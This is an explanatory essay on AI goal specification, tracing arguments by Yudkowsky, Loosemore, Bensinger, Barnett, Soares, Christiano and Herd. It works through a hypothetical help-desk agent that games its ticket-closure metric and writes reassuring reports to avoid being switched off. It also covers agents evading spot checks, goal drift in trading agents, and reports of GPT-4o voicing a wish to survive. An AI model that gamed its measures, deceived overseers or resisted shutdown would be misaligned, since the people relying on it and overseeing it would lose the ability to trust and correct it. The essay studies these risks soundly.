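In a 2007 essay, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a machine that makes a chosen outcome happen by resetting time until it does. A man's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He can't describe everything he wants, so he asks the machine to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far away.

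The machine has no mind, so it hasn't misunderstood anything. The story is about how much information a wish contains. The man wants his mother alive, unhurt and not terrified, and he'd reject a rescue that killed the neighbours. Any condition he leaves out of the wish has no effect on what the machine does.

In the early 2010s, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected to stories about intelligent machines with the same flaw. In one such story, engineers tell a superintelligent system to make people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that a system clever enough to do this by force would also be clever enough to see that it was an absurd reading of the instruction. If it ignored so much contrary evidence here, he reasoned, it would presumably do so elsewhere, and it would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

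Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, replied in 2013 that the system could know perfectly well what its makers meant and not care. "Care" here only means that the system's choices depend on it. A standard formula for an ideal decision-maker shows why the two can separate. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if it takes that action, and U(o) is the score it assigns to that outcome. Everything the system knows about people, including what they meant, goes into P. Its choices serve what they meant only if U rewards that, or if people's reactions affect something that U does reward.

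Suppose U counts tickets closed over ten weeks. An agent that closes only solved tickets gets 700 a week, or 7,000 in all. One that closes tickets without reading them gets 950 a week, or 9,500, unless the head of support finds out in the first week and switches it off, which leaves it with 950. If p is the chance that she finds out, closing tickets unread is worth

9,500(1 − p) + 950p

This is more than 7,000 whenever p is below about 29%. The agent knows exactly what the user wants and uses that knowledge to predict when she'd switch it off. If p is 40%, it does honest work. If it could cut p to 20% by writing reassuring weekly reports, closing tickets unread would be worth 7,790, so it would have a reason to write the reports. A better understanding of the user could make such an agent more deceptive.

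The weak point in Loosemore's argument is that the agent's beliefs don't contradict each other. "She wants solved problems" and "closing tickets unread gets more of them closed" are both true, and a system can accept both without making an error that would spoil its reasoning elsewhere. Loosemore's objection is stronger against a system that has been told to do what people mean and then interprets that instruction absurdly, because that would be a failure of understanding.

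Bensinger's reply also assumed that programmers would have to give a system its goals while it was still too simple to understand human wishes. By the time it did understand them, it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had. Language models, however, learn a great deal about what people mean from ordinary text before developers train them to act as assistants. Developers can therefore refer to human intentions in training and expect the model to have some grasp of them, which removes one obstacle that Bensinger described.

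Some current agents recognise a problem and leave it alone. In most AutoResearchEval runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and didn't fix it, and several of Menon and colleagues' trading agents could state their current goal but kept stocks bought for the old one. Limited effort or a badly worded prompt could explain these cases just as well as indifference. The cases still count against the idea that a system that can state the right goal will automatically act on it. They are weak evidence about whether a far more capable system would pursue a measure against an intention it understood, which is what Bensinger and Loosemore were arguing about.

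### Barnett's argument about language models

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that language models gave reason to doubt some older claims about how hard it is to specify values. MIRI's researchers had often used examples in which somebody writes a value function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and leaves out most of what matters. In a 2017 talk, one of them, Nate Soares, described an enchanted broom that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and that floods the workshop. The owner would also want the function to include a penalty for flooding, a much larger one for killing somebody, and many other terms.

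Barnett observed that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary outcomes about as well as a person can. Someone could describe an outcome to the model and ask how good it was, instead of writing out all the terms of the missing function. Barnett's point was that people could now use a model for much of what that function was meant to do, before any superintelligence existed. Barnett distinguished this from the claim that an advanced AI would understand human values, which MIRI had always expected, and from the claim that it would be motivated by them.

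Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the older arguments. He said they were about getting human values into a system's preferences, and included no prediction that a system would fail to represent those values in its knowledge. In terms of the formula, he had been writing about U, and a model's good answers to moral questions show what is in P.

Soares says he has long thought that most of the alignment problem lies in pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, and much less of it in deciding what to point it at. He expects the first powerful AI systems to be a tangle of connected parts with no separate goal, whose eventual behaviour depends on how they resolve their internal tensions. If so, a perfect value function would be of limited use, because engineers wouldn't know how to make the system pursue it reliably.

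Barnett's claim that people can now consult a model about how good an outcome is matters more for improving a help desk than whether he read MIRI correctly. There is decent evidence for the claim, since the model that compared racing agents in Gran Turismo agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other.

Choosing a measure is harder than answering Barnett's kind of question, because someone who asks a model about an outcome has already decided which facts to describe. If the head of support writes that the desk closed 950 tickets and answered them in two minutes, the model may well approve, but it won't if she adds that 350 customers still have their problems. To choose a measure, the model has to decide in advance which facts someone should collect. In RubricBench, models were much worse at choosing criteria than at applying good ones.

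Barnett's standard of roughly human judgement is sensible for many purposes, but an agent that optimises against a judge will tend to find the judge's mistakes, and human judges make mistakes too. Evidence about current models bears quite directly on Barnett's claim but only weakly on Yudkowsky's and Soares's, which concern what would drive more capable systems.

### Christiano's conference organiser

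Even if the system knows a good measure and is disposed to use it, the user still needs some reason to believe this. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered the problem from the user's side in a thought experiment that long predates modern language models. His question, presented in Arbital's *The steering problem*, is whether programmers who could call on human-level abilities such as predicting and planning could write a program as useful as a well-motivated person with those abilities.

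He calls the person Hugh and says a program is as useful as Hugh for some task if any project that relies on Hugh could switch to the program without much extra cost, time, human labour or side effects. A program that does Hugh's job only while someone checks every step fails the labour condition, because people can leave Hugh alone with a loosely described goal.

Christiano's example is a capable AI that has to run an academic conference. He considers three ways to direct it:

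- The organisers could specify exactly what makes a conference good. Their requirements are so many and so varied that this would take too long, and might be impossible.
- They could have the AI imitate successful conference organisers. It could never do better than the people it copied, and would probably do worse unless somebody explained which of their habits mattered and why.
- They could tell it to maximise the participants' satisfaction. It would then maximise whatever they measured. A thorough evaluation would add greatly to the cost of the conference, and a quick one would produce a conference designed to do well on a quick evaluation.

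An invented example shows how the last of these goes wrong. If 500 people each spend two minutes on a form, the evaluation takes about 17 hours of their time, but the organiser can raise the score by handing out the form during the closing party. Interviewing each participant for an hour six months later, about what they learned and whom they now work with, would be much harder to distort, but it would take 500 hours and the results would come long after the conference.

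More computing power doesn't remove the difficulty. Christiano considers a box that can run any algorithm in a single step, which would be at least as good as Hugh at every precisely stated task. Even with this box, it isn't clear how to build a useful conference organiser. The box would find the steps to any defined result, but people would still have to define a good conference and decide what to observe.

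An obvious alternative in Arbital's version is to keep people in charge and use AI systems as assistants. Christiano thinks this is right while the systems are limited, but that it gets harder later because people cost far more than machines, are slow, and may not understand the work. He compares the last problem to a physics undergraduate supervising a team of world-class physicists.

The problem of having too little time for oversight has partly arrived. He imagines a million people overseeing a billion or a trillion machines, which is between a thousand and a million machines each. One Anthropic engineer has already set 1,000 agents to work on an operating system. Dividing an eight-hour day equally among 1,000 agents would give each about 29 seconds. With a million agents, each would get about three hundredths of a second.

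Nobody has to check everything. If the head of support calls 64 customers at random, she will almost certainly discover that a third of tickets were closed without a solution. Spot checks are much worse at finding rare harm. If one reply in 1,000 leaks private data, 64 checks have only about a 6% chance of catching a leak. Customers might not know about the leak, so a call could miss it even if she picked the right customer.

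Spot checks also get less informative when the system expects them. Christiano warns that an agent whose goal is almost right would have a motive to avoid revealing the difference. The agent that counts closures, for example, gains from anything that makes discovery less likely. Christiano suggests looking for systems that learn which outcomes are good, an approach that work on assistance games later developed. He also suggests looking for goals that don't lead a system to resist correction when they are slightly wrong.

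Some of Christiano's original argument is out of date. He thought that machines probably wouldn't reproduce human abilities for decades, and he modelled those abilities as clean black boxes that answer questions or maximise rewards. He considered the objection that the rich, messy abilities of real systems might be easier to use than these boxes, but thought it unwise to rely on that. The objection looks stronger now. Language models start out by imitating human writing, and people can often get useful results from them with a loosely worded task, without first solving the steering problem in general.

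His dilemma about evaluation has held up much better. Developers who train models on rubrics face the same choice between a cheap grader and a trustworthy one. The dilemma largely disappears where a program can check the result cheaply and completely, as Lean does for proofs. The comparison with the physics undergraduate doesn't apply in those cases, because the undergraduate can run the checker. It still applies to a conference, or to a research paper whose metric only a specialist would know to question.

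### Systems that examine their own goals

To choose measures well, a system has to ask what a goal is for. Asking this about closing tickets leads it to solving problems, and asking it about solving problems leads it to keeping customers who can use the software. In a 2025 essay, the AI alignment researcher Seth Herd argued that a system trained to ask this about its users' goals may eventually ask it about its own.

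Herd describes a hypothetical successor to Claude that thinks at length, remembers some of its conclusions and initially behaves very well. Its training has taught it to clarify uncertain goals, because an agent that doesn't know the purpose of a subtask may do the wrong one. When it asks why it is fixing a web page, it finds the answer in the user's request. If it then asks why it is following the request, it finds no written answer, because developers shaped its most basic goals through training and those goals exist only as tendencies in its parameters. It might conclude that it should keep helping users, or that its training was really about something else.

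Herd worries that a system that starts with good intentions could still reason about questions unlike any in its training, such as what its values would imply if it had far more power. Its conclusions could then persist in its memory. This could happen without a hidden plan or a flaw in the user's instruction. Herd doesn't predict what the conclusions would be, and thinks that nobody can.

In the discussion of the essay, one participant objected that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. People can question why they get thirsty and wish they didn't, but they still get thirsty. Developers have used enormous amounts of computation to train models to follow instructions, so perhaps a model can't reason its way out of following them either. Herd replied that hunger strikers adopt a new goal through reasoning and suffer or die for it, even though they remain hungry. He accepted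 part of the criticism and, in many places, replaced "changing" goals with "re-interpreting" them.

The two examples are compatible. The striker still feels hunger, but it has less influence on what they do. It makes little difference to a user whether an agent has replaced its goal of following instructions or kept that goal but changed whose instructions it follows.

Another participant expected future systems to resemble current ones, with better behaviour on average and more serious oddities at the extremes. A third suggested an experiment to test whether a model given slightly contradictory goals settles on one over a very long context. A discussion of Soares's views included a related example, in which a system that aims to produce water might learn that water can contain ordinary or heavy hydrogen. It could choose one kind, divide its effort between them, or keep switching and undo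 its own work. Like the help-desk agent, it has to choose between acceptable specifications, but the goal is its own and it may see no reason to ask anyone.

A good employee asks what the manager is trying to achieve but seldom asks why they should work for the manager at all. Looking one level up has benefits, as in Wentworth and Lorell's example of the restaurant cook, and training might teach agents to stop at a similar point. Telling a system to find out what a goal is for doesn't tell it where to stop asking, so that limit has to come from something else in its training or design. Codex repeats the user's objective at every round, but this doesn't give the model a reason to treat that objective as final.

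Direct evidence is scarce. Herd found one study, from 2024, that tested whether models of the GPT-4 era would move sensibly from a subgoal back to its parent goal, and none that tested what happens when a model reasons at length about its most basic goals. In some long conversations, GPT-4o reportedly began to claim that it was conscious and wanted to survive. These anecdotes suggest that a model's stated goals can shift over a long exchange, but the users' messages may have caused the shift. The goal-drift experiments are better controlled, but their agents were choosing stocks, and the task gave them no reason to consider the purpose of their instructions.
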